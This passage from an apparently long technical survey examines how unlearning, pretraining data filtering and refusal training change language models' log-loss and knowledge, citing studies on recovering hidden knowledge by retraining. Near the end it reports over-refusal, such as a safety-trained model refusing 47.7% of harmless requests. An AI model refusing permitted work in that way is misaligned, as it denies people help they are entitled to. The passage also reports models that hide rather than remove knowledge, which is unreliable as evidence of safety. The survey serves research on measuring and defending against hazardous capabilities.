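Methods are hard to compare because the ones that forget more usually do more damage. *Compared to What?* stops them all at a common point. *Compared to What?* used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which first learned the birth cities of 108 invented people. Each method then had to remove 48 of these facts. The study kept the earliest copy of each model that met three conditions:

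- accuracy on the 48 facts was at most 0.15, where guessing among the 12 cities gets 0.083;
- accuracy on the other 60 was at least 0.8 times its starting value;
- perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times its starting value, a rise of 0.18 nats.

The study also included reference models whose internal state was known. Some had never seen the 48 facts. Others were built to hide them by training the upper layers to stop giving the answers while the lower layers stayed frozen, so the lower layers encoded the facts exactly as before.

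These suppressed models met the conditions easily, with little rise in perplexity. Methods that could change the whole network met them less easily. On Qwen3, NPO and gradient difference generally pushed perplexity past the limit before the model had forgotten enough. One of three NPO runs qualified with perplexity at 1.06 times its starting value, but the others qualified only after the limit was raised to 1.35. RMU narrowly qualified, at 1.195, after extra training. On GPT-2, RMU never brought accuracy on the facts below 99% before perplexity passed the limit.

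A small rise in general log-loss is therefore poor evidence that unlearning has removed anything. In this experiment, the method that stopped a model answering with the smallest rise left the knowledge in place. Questions about the 48 people, even reworded ones, barely distinguished the suppressed models from those that had never learned the facts.

The loss on the forgotten answers did distinguish them. For Qwen3, the average figures in nats were:

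| Model | Loss on the forgotten city | Excess over the never-taught model | Excess on people no model had learned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| NPO (three runs) | 35 to 58 | 23 to 46 | 10 to 15 |
| Suppressed by construction | about 70 | 58 to 61 | 13 to 21 |

A model that never learned someone's birthplace should not give the true city an especially low probability, but every unlearned model did. The right-hand column covers people whose birthplaces no model ever learned, so it measures general damage. The rest of the excess loss is specific to the forgotten facts, which suggests that the model still holds some information about them. This test requires access to the model's probabilities and a never-taught model for comparison. The models were small and each fact was a single token, so the gaps could be quite different for real knowledge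 in a large model.

### Exploding perplexity and surviving knowledge

Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, tried to make two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forget Elon Musk. They trained on 300 questions and answers about him but tested with questions that never name him. Each gives one fact about an unnamed person and asks the model to pick out another fact about the same person. They kept only questions that the original model answered correctly, so every model starts at 100%. Their perplexities, converted to rises in log-loss, give this table:

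| Model and method | Rise on forgotten answers (nats) | Rise on general text (nats) | Indirect questions still correct | Questions on related people still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, gradient ascent | 3.9 | 1.0 | 58% | 77% |
| Qwen3, gradient difference | 3.3 | 0.8 | 69% | 74% |
| Qwen3, NPO | 6.9 | 1.9 | 65% | 76% |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 23.7 | 2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 20.6 | 1.7 | 40% | 52% |
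| Llama 3, NPO | 7.9 | 2.9 | 35% | 37% |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) raised Qwen3's perplexity on the answers it was trained to forget from 2.5 to 2,531, but the model still answered 65% of the indirect questions and wrote Musk's name in its reasoning on 92% of them. Gradient ascent raised Llama 3's perplexity to 48 billion, but the model also lost about half of its related knowledge. NPO raised the loss on the forget set by a similar amount in both models, yet Qwen3 kept most of its knowledge of related people and Llama 3 lost most of it. From the forget-set loss alone, the two models would have appeared to fare about equally.

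Unlearning damaged Qwen3 severely, raising its loss on general text by 0.8 to 1.9 nats, and the model answered about a quarter of the related questions incorrectly. Maharjan and Liu also had no retrained model, so we don't know how many indirect questions a model could answer using only articles about Musk's companies. Musk's name in the reasoning is stronger evidence of retained knowledge, because a model that had never encountered him could not have produced it.

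Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far damage spreads through other subjects. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned every set separately. For one combination, gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also tested the model with multiple-choice questions based on the passages:

| Text | Perplexity, relative to before | Rise in log-loss (nats) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
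|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 1.60 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 1.25 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 0.84 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and about 3 on other topics. The increases in loss followed the same order but in different proportions. On the same topic, loss rose nearly four fifths as much as on the forget set, while accuracy fell only two fifths as much. Even on the forget set, the model still answered most of the questions it could answer before.

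Converting the rise on other topics into a compute-equivalent is also badly misleading. Under the running example's scaling law, a rise from 2.00 to 2.84 is equivalent to keeping a few trillionths of the training compute. A model trained that little couldn't answer any questions, but this one lost about 3 points. Gradient ascent seems to have harmed the model's prediction of wording much more than its knowledge of facts.

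NPO and a method called UNDIAL did much less damage, raising perplexity on the forget set by factors of 1.05 to 1.65. In all six combinations of model and method, the average rise was largest on the forget set and smallest on other topics. Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage before any unlearning, and the most useful predictor was how close in meaning the test text was to the forget set.

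### Equal losses, different predictions

An unlearned model can have the same loss on the forget set as a retrained model and still behave differently, because log-loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. Suppose the retrained model, which was never taught a person's birthplace, gives the true city a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% over many cities. The unlearned model could also give the true city 1% but put the other 99% on Oslo. Both models have a loss of 4.61 nats, although the retrained model is uncertain and the unlearned model is confidently wrong.

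Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, demonstrated this with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They made the networks forget every example of one digit and compared the results with networks retrained without it. Four methods ended with zero accuracy on the forgotten digit and almost the same loss, between 4.37 and 4.40 nats, close to the retrained networks' 4.4 or so. Yet the typical difference between their raw scores and the retrained networks' ranged from 0.009 to 0.509, a factor of about 58.

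The closest match came from SimNPO, a relative of NPO. At its usual setting, the weight on its forget term had shrunk to about one ten-thousandth, so the method did little more than train on the retained data. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the settings of NPO and SimNPO, each method behaved as the other had.

The same experiments also give figures for the difference between untraining and unlearning. When the forget set was a random sample of 200 images, the retrained networks had a loss of only about 0.33 on it, because they had learned the same digits from other images. A method that used a target loss of 4.4 in both cases would raise the loss on the random sample far too much.

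A difference in raw scores can overstate a difference in behaviour, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' evidence on language models is also limited. In a model with a billion parameters, they could partly predict which retained examples unlearning would disturb most, but not how large the disturbance would be. The digit experiment still refutes the general claim that equal losses imply equal behaviour. Checking the loss on the forget set can therefore show that unlearning failed, but not that it succeeded.

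### Recovery as a test

If knowledge comes back after a brief retraining that could not have taught it, the model still had it. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this principle to test unlearning methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the forgotten facts into two groups, so that knowing the facts in one would not help anyone guess those in the other. They then retrained the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The methods they tested had therefore mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

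Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that retraining on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance. Even without retraining, rewording the questions or putting a few solved examples before them could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

The test needs a control because practice with a question format can improve scores by itself. Suppose a model answered 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 27% after unlearning, and 70% after retraining on the other group. If a model that was never taught the material scores 30% after the same retraining, the unlearned model has recovered $(70-30)/(80-30)$, or 80%, of the missing knowledge.

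*Compared to What?* ran a controlled version of this test, retraining models on half of the forgotten people and testing them on the rest. Both NPO and RMU failed, because the models relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never seen them. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's hidden states, did little better on these models than on the never-taught model. The probes did find the facts in models built to hide them, so they can detect some hidden knowledge. But a developer who relied on the probes alone would have released models that could easily regain what they had supposedly forgotten.

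Failing to recover knowledge by retraining is weaker evidence than recovering it, since a longer or different retraining might succeed. Deeb and Roger suggest that knowledge added in a late, separate round of training is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. TOFU and *Compared to What?* both use facts added late, so methods that pass these tests may still fail to remove hazardous knowledge learned throughout pretraining.

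### Which losses point to which outcome

Comparing a model's loss on forget, related and unrelated text with that of a retrained model can help show whether knowledge was removed, hidden or damaged. When retraining is impractical, Yoon and colleagues suggest a substitute such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it saw the forget set.

| Forget text | Related text | Unrelated text | Outcome it supports |
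|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the retrained model's loss | Close to the retrained model's loss | Close to the retrained model's loss | Removal, if the knowledge does not return after brief retraining |
| Far above the retrained model's loss | Little changed | Little changed | Suppression |
| Far above the retrained model's loss | Far above the retrained model's loss | Clearly higher than before | General damage, perhaps with the knowledge still present |
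| Below the retrained model's loss | Little changed | Little changed | Incomplete forgetting |

A rise in loss on related text is not always damage, because the retrained model may show the same rise. The unrelated text should cover several languages, since unlearning in one language can raise the loss in others.

Intervention A raised the running example's loss on hazardous text from 2.00 to 5.00 and left its loss on all other text at 2.00. If a model trained without any hazardous text would have a loss of 2.60 on it, A raised the loss 2.40 nats per token above that level, which points to suppression. The unchanged loss on ordinary text also points to suppression if that text includes harmless chemistry, because removing what the model had learned about making nerve agents would probably have made a textbook passage on organophosphates, the family of compounds they belong to, at least slightly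 harder to predict.

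## Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

Unlearning often fails because a model has already learned the subject and later training only hides it. A developer can instead keep the subject out of pretraining. If this works, the model's log-loss is higher on that subject and changes little on other text. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model. Large developers publish few details of such filtering, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models that researchers trained to study it.

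### Dropping whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter drops every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the final stage of training it runs the flagged documents through a small classifier and keeps about half of them.

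The researchers tested the models on biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, which cover knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on the original questions, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presents each option to the model separately and counts the one with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

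| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, answers ranked by perplexity | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the filtered models had almost no knowledge of the subject, as measured by the perplexity ranking. Scores on the general benchmarks barely changed under the strong filter and improved slightly under the weak one.

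Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model they describe only as medium-sized. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the model's margin over guessing. Perplexity on prose and code did not rise significantly, and accuracy did not fall significantly on MMLU as a whole or on its chemistry and biology questions. More aggressive settings mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

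The classifier that scored best on synthetic test documents did not improve the filter. It was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, and when Chen and colleagues added it as a second stage, the pretrained model's accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter discards the harmless sentences around a hazardous passage and misses hazardous sentences in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured both problems on educational web pages. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of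 all documents contained at least one medical token.

They therefore trained a classifier to label each token. It reads the text on both sides, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then used the labels in two ways. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter at noon", and suppose that the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" as medical:

- With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but the training program ignores its loss on the three marked words. The model learns to predict "at noon" and gets no practice at predicting "catheter".
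- With removal, the program also replaces the marked words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At any given loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than models trained with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. After chat training, one model trained with medical tokens masked attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

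### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Filters depend on accurate labels, and nobody can label a web-sized corpus perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method developed at Anthropic that tolerates missed documents. The model still learns the unwanted subject, but the method is meant to store that knowledge in parameters that the developer later deletes.

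The developer reserves a small share of the parameters in every layer for the subject. Text labelled as being about the subject updates only these reserved parameters. The training program switches them off for some of the text that is clearly about other things, so the model learns to work without them. All remaining text, including any hazardous documents that the classifier missed, updates the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

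Missed documents do less harm with this method than with a filter. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject also changes mostly those parameters. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the size of the updates. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. A filter that missed the same tokens would have let the model learn Spanish from all 144 million.

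In their more realistic experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles supply 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. They compared the result with training on filtered data, using a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

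### A rise restated as a compute slowdown

A loss of 3.00 on medical text means little without a comparison. Researchers can supply one by training a series of unfiltered models with different amounts of compute and measuring each one's loss on the same medical text. They then find the amount of compute at which an unfiltered model would match the filtered one. If $C_f$ is the compute that the filtered model used and $C_b$ is the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on the subject, the slowdown is

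$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

Suppose a series of unfiltered models has these (invented) losses:

| Training compute | Loss on medical text | Loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of the full amount | 3.40 | 3.20 |
| 1/100 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| 1/10 | 2.65 | 2.45 |
| Full amount | 2.35 | 2.15 |

A filtered model trained with the full amount has a loss of 3.00 on medical text and 2.15 on other text. Its slowdown is 100 on medical text and 1 (no slowdown) on other text. If medical text makes up 5% of the test corpus, the average loss rises from 2.16 to 2.19. Converting this average to a slowdown in the same way gives about 1.3, which is wrong for both kinds of text.

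Within the range of the series, the conversion by subject is also more reliable than the earlier compute-equivalents because it doesn't depend on a guess at the lowest achievable loss.

For their largest models, Rathi and Radford report a more than 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine with token removal and about a 30-fold slowdown with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. In smaller models, waiting until 40% of the way through training to start masking made it roughly ten times less effective.

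The 7,000-fold figure is less precise than it looks. In this study, training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold cut in compute therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with roughly 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the figure seems to rely on extrapolating the curve well below that size.

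Shilov and colleagues express the same comparison as a penalty, which is how much less compute, as a percentage, an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. A 95% penalty is a 20-fold slowdown, and a 99% penalty is a 100-fold slowdown.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
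| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative penalties mean that the filtered models predicted general text better than the unfiltered model. The researchers gave every model the same compute, so the filtered models trained more on general articles. On a test corpus with little biology, this kind of filtering could lower the average log-loss.

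A slowdown can understate how much knowledge is missing. If a large filtered model and a small unfiltered model both have a loss of 3.00 on medical text, the large one probably knows less medicine, because its better general English helps it predict the ordinary words in a medical paper. Rathi and Radford reduced this problem by removing the non-medical tokens from their medical test set.

### Low probability without ignorance

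A slowdown can also overstate how much knowledge a model has lost, because the model can score badly on a subject just by giving the subject's vocabulary low probability. At each position, ordinary training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others. If a filter masks every use of a drug's name, training only lowers that name's score. The model may then give the name a tiny probability even where the context makes it the obvious choice.

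Suppose that a sentence is about to name a drug. A model gives a total probability of 0.5 to ten drug names and 0.5 to other words. If it knows which drug treats the disease, it gives that name 0.40. If it doesn't know, it gives each name 0.05. Now suppose that training has also divided the odds of all ten names by 1,000. A correction that raises all ten scores by the same amount undoes this:

| Model | Loss on the correct name | Loss after correction |
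|---|---|---|
| Knows the drug | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knows the drug but avoids all drug names | 7.13 | 0.92 |
| Does not know the drug | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Does not know the drug and avoids all drug names | 9.21 | 3.00 |

Before the correction, the model that contains the knowledge but avoids drug names has a much higher loss than the model that lacks the knowledge and doesn't avoid them. Only the corrected losses rank the models by how much knowledge they contain.

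Shilov and colleagues made such a correction in the gradient masking study before comparing losses. After training each model, including the filtered ones, they fitted one adjustable number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score. They fitted the numbers on text about the unwanted subject and on other text, giving the other text a hundred times as much weight. The penalties on biology are therefore unlikely to come only from generally lower scores for biological words. The loss also rose across a broad range of biology tokens, so a few extreme tokens don't explain the rise.

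The correction uses one fixed number per token, so it can't undo a model's tendency to avoid a word only in certain contexts. The heavy weight on other text also limits how far the correction can raise the probability of a biological term. Shilov and colleagues didn't apply the correction when they estimated how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Their figure of 965,000 tokens may be too low, because a model that avoided Spanish words would appear to know less Spanish than it did.

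Rathi and Radford don't report such a correction. They acknowledge that loss is a favourable measure of masking's success, because masking acts directly on it, and they added the exam questions and written answers for that reason. Those results are good evidence of ignorance. When a model ranks four drug names, a penalty that applies equally to all four cancels out. The ranking by perplexity in *Deep Ignorance* has the same advantage. But exam scores near chance can't confirm a 7,000-fold slowdown, and avoidance of medical vocabulary may explain part of the gap between 7,000 and 30. A document filter leaves many medical words in the training text, so it should cause less avoidance.

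### How much retraining brings the subject back

Retraining, which exposed hidden knowledge after unlearning, can also test filtering. Rathi and Radford compared their largest filtered models with a model they had treated with the unlearning method RMU. They trained each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model. Compared with the RMU model, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens, the model with masked tokens 3 times, and the model with removed tokens 13 times.

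RMU nevertheless produced the highest loss before retraining, about 10.7 nats, or three times the loss from token removal. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5 nats, so the RMU model was predicting medical text only slightly better than a uniform guess. Yet its loss dropped steeply within a few steps of retraining. A developer who judged the methods by their initial loss would have picked RMU, which was the easiest to reverse.

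In the Wikipedia experiment, the RMU model recovered the unfiltered model's loss on biology after 13 million biology tokens. The model trained with the weak filter took 85 million, and the models trained with the strict filter and with selective gradient masking each took 92 million. The whole corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so these last two models needed roughly two thirds as much biology as an ordinary model would see in one pass through it. One would expect this if they had never learned most of that knowledge.

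O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model's original accuracy. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve their answers on the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, the researchers say they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining on good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data. Suitable data can be expensive, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

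The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. Given the abstract of a paper containing the answer, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A model with a high loss on a subject may therefore still be useful for it if it can use a search engine.

### Neighbouring knowledge and the recognition of harm

Filtering removes useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind, and the Wikipedia penalties show that the amount depends heavily on the filter. The strict filter did one percentage point better on biology than the weak one, but it raised the penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment from 7% to 67%. Part of the weak filter's 7% may be unavoidable, because facts about biology help a model predict medical text.

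Crude filters make the problem worse. In a test on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The loss of harmless text hardly affected scores on general benchmarks, perhaps because they contain few questions on topics closely related to biological weapons.

Another objection is that a model needs some experience of harmful text to recognise and avoid it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports this for toxic language. Models trained on more toxic text were better at identifying toxicity, and their internal representations of it were less mixed up with other features. They produced more toxic output at first, but later training could reduce it more easily. A developer who filtered out toxic text to raise the loss on it as far as possible might therefore end up with a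 more toxic product. Too much toxic data, however, could also make toxicity harder to control.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite with medicine, though the effect depended on the method. They trained their chat models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Loss masking did slightly worse than no filtering, and the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

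Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise medicine after token filtering because medical terms are unfamiliar to it. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way because it mostly uses words that also appear in harmless training text. O'Brien and colleagues propose that precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents and disappears when they are removed, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge and can arise from ordinary text. Both explanations are still hypotheses, but they fit the results so far, and they imply that aiming for a high loss makes more sense for nerve-agent chemistry than for insults.

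Filtered models also recognise unfamiliar subjects only coarsely. In the smallest models, token filtering made it much harder to tell neurology text from infectious disease text, although the models could still separate medicine from everything else. A developer who removed several subjects this way could probably train the model to refuse all of them, but would struggle to give it a different policy for each.

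## Refusal training and human feedback: a changed objective

Refusal training and reinforcement learning from human feedback are meant mainly to change a model's output, while filtering and unlearning are meant to change its knowledge. Refusal training and human feedback raise log-loss even if they leave the model's knowledge intact.

When a base model gives refusals a probability of 0.02 after some request, that is an estimate that 2% of the replies people write to such requests are refusals. If training raises the probability to 0.98, the model will refuse 98% of the time, and the probability is no longer an estimate of how web authors behave. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* starts from this difference between the objective of predicting the next token of a web page and the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

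### What counts as a changed objective

Let $p$ be the training distribution and $t$ the distribution that would best satisfy the new training goal. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, $t$ is the starting distribution tilted by reward. A model has a changed objective if $t$ differs from $p$ and training has moved the model towards $t$. A model that reaches $t$ has an excess loss of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t)$ on the training distribution. If the model matched $p$ before this training, reaching $t$ raises its loss by that amount, and any further rise has another cause.

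A changed objective is different from a suppressed capability, which is an ability that a model has but doesn't show. Training a model to open every reply with a greeting changes its objective but suppresses nothing. A base model that can do arithmetic will probably still make mistakes when it continues a school essay full of them, so its capability is suppressed even though its objective hasn't changed. Refusal training usually changes the objective and suppresses a capability, since the model stops giving dangerous answers but keeps most of the knowledge behind them.

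### The loss from refusing

Suppose that 2% of natural replies to a harmful request are refusals and that training makes it 98%. A reply that complies is now 49 times less probable, so its loss rises by $\ln 49$, or 3.89 nats. The loss on a refusal falls by the same amount. Since 98% of natural replies comply, the excess loss is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} = 0.96\ln 49 \approx 3.74 \text{ nats per reply}.$$

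If replies are 200 tokens long, that is 0.019 nats per token. The calculation assumes that the model matched the data beforehand and that training leaves the relative probabilities of different refusals, and of different compliant replies, as they were. Other refusal rates give these figures:

| Refusal rate after training | Excess loss per reply (nats) | Excess loss per token, over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
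| 50% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 2.16 | 0.011 |
| 98% | 3.74 | 0.019 |
| 99.9% | 6.67 | 0.033 |

These numbers are far larger than the 0.0059 nats for making a one-in-a-thousand event a thousand times rarer, because refusal training makes the model do the opposite of what people usually do. But they apply only to replies to harmful requests. If such replies make up one in 10,000 tokens of a web corpus, a refusal rate of 98% raises the running example's loss from 2.00 to about 2.000002, a difference too small to measure. Refusals therefore can't explain a noticeable rise on ordinary text, and the gap of 0.30 nats on Wikipedia articles between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 must have other causes.

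### The first few tokens of a reply

The opening words of a reply usually determine whether it is a refusal, so most of the 3.74 nats should fall on those words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When the researchers paired each instruction with a harmful answer, the per-token KL divergence between the chat model and its base model was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later on.

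Refusal training can work by changing only the opening of a reply because base models usually continue a refusal once it has been started. Llama 2's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I cannot", the figure dropped to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it dropped to 2.1%. They also point out that ordinary training does little to change the model's predictions later in a reply. People who write example replies don't begin with a dangerous answer and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores only replies the model generates, which soon nearly always begin with a refusal.

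If the whole 3.74-nat rise falls on the first five tokens, the loss on each rises by 0.75 nats on average and the loss on the other 195 doesn't change. A model with slight general damage could have the same average rise of 0.019 nats per token, but spread evenly through the reply. The lack of change on later tokens also suggests that the chat model can still predict a dangerous answer about as well as its base model, as one would expect if the capability is only suppressed. This evidence is indirect because Qi and colleagues averaged over the chat model's predictions, whereas log-loss averages over text people wrote.

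### Can a changed objective excuse any rise?

A developer could blame a changed objective for any rise in log-loss, including one caused by real damage, but this explanation can be tested. If refusal training changed only the objective, the model's scores on unrelated tasks should stay the same, and the rise should be limited to the behaviour the developer trained.

InstructGPT failed this test in 2022. Its scores fell not only on the two reading-comprehension benchmarks already mentioned but also on French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. OpenAI's researchers called this an "alignment tax" because the procedure lowered performance on tasks people may care about. A model can follow instructions without translating badly, and the remedy described earlier, adding a term for predicting pretraining text, greatly reduced these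 declines too. People who rated the models' replies preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so a model can become much more useful and still have some avoidable damage.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that the effect of this training on benchmark scores depended on model size. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The smaller ones got worse at a wide range of benchmarks. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained only the question, and equally well when it also contained a few solved examples. Solved examples show a base model what kind of answer to give, so the training may have made the large models' knowledge easier to draw out without adding to it.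 Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about alignment training.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Since 2025 researchers have measured a similar cost in reasoning models, often under the name "safety tax". Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

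| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal training almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at mathematics and science than before it had any reasoning training. A mathematics exam contains nothing to refuse, so the drop is not an intended result of the changed objective. The training may still have suppressed the model's ability rather than removed it. The DirectRefusal examples all have brief reasoning, and the model may have learned to reason briefly about everything. Brief retraining on mathematics would help show whether the ability was suppressed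 or lost.

Much of the cost seems to come from the wording of the training examples. Developers often take safety examples from another model, and Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the unfamiliar text was doing the harm. They had a model with 7 billion parameters, s1.1-7B, rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them:

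| Model | MATH500 | Average of four reasoning benchmarks | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 81.4% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| After DirectRefusal, original wording | 10.2% | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| After DirectRefusal, the model's own wording | 65.6% | 48.7% | 96.3% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning accuracy but lowered safety by three points. It helped less on another set of examples, STAR-1, where it raised the reasoning average by 3.4 points. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests and needed little training to refuse them.

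A method from November 2026 works on the training updates instead of the examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as the fall in a model's average reasoning score, or zero if the score doesn't fall. At each step, their program computes the gradient of the safety loss, $g_s$, and of the reasoning loss, $g_r$. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

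$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

This removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. The rest is at right angles to the reasoning gradient, so a small enough step has almost no effect on reasoning.

The average score across mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 45.9% to 47.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% in one with 7 billion, and from 73.4% to 73.8% in one with 14 billion. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. So safety training doesn't inevitably cause a large loss of capability. But some individual scores fell more than the averages, such as one coding benchmark on which the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%. The training also included mathematics and coding problems, which may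 have offset some of the damage.

In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its reasoning ability after safety training but refused many more harmless requests, a change that task scores alone would not show. Before the training, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, averaged over three test sets. When Sun and colleagues used a version of their method with no harmless requests in the training data, the rate rose to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests brought it down to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate.

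### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

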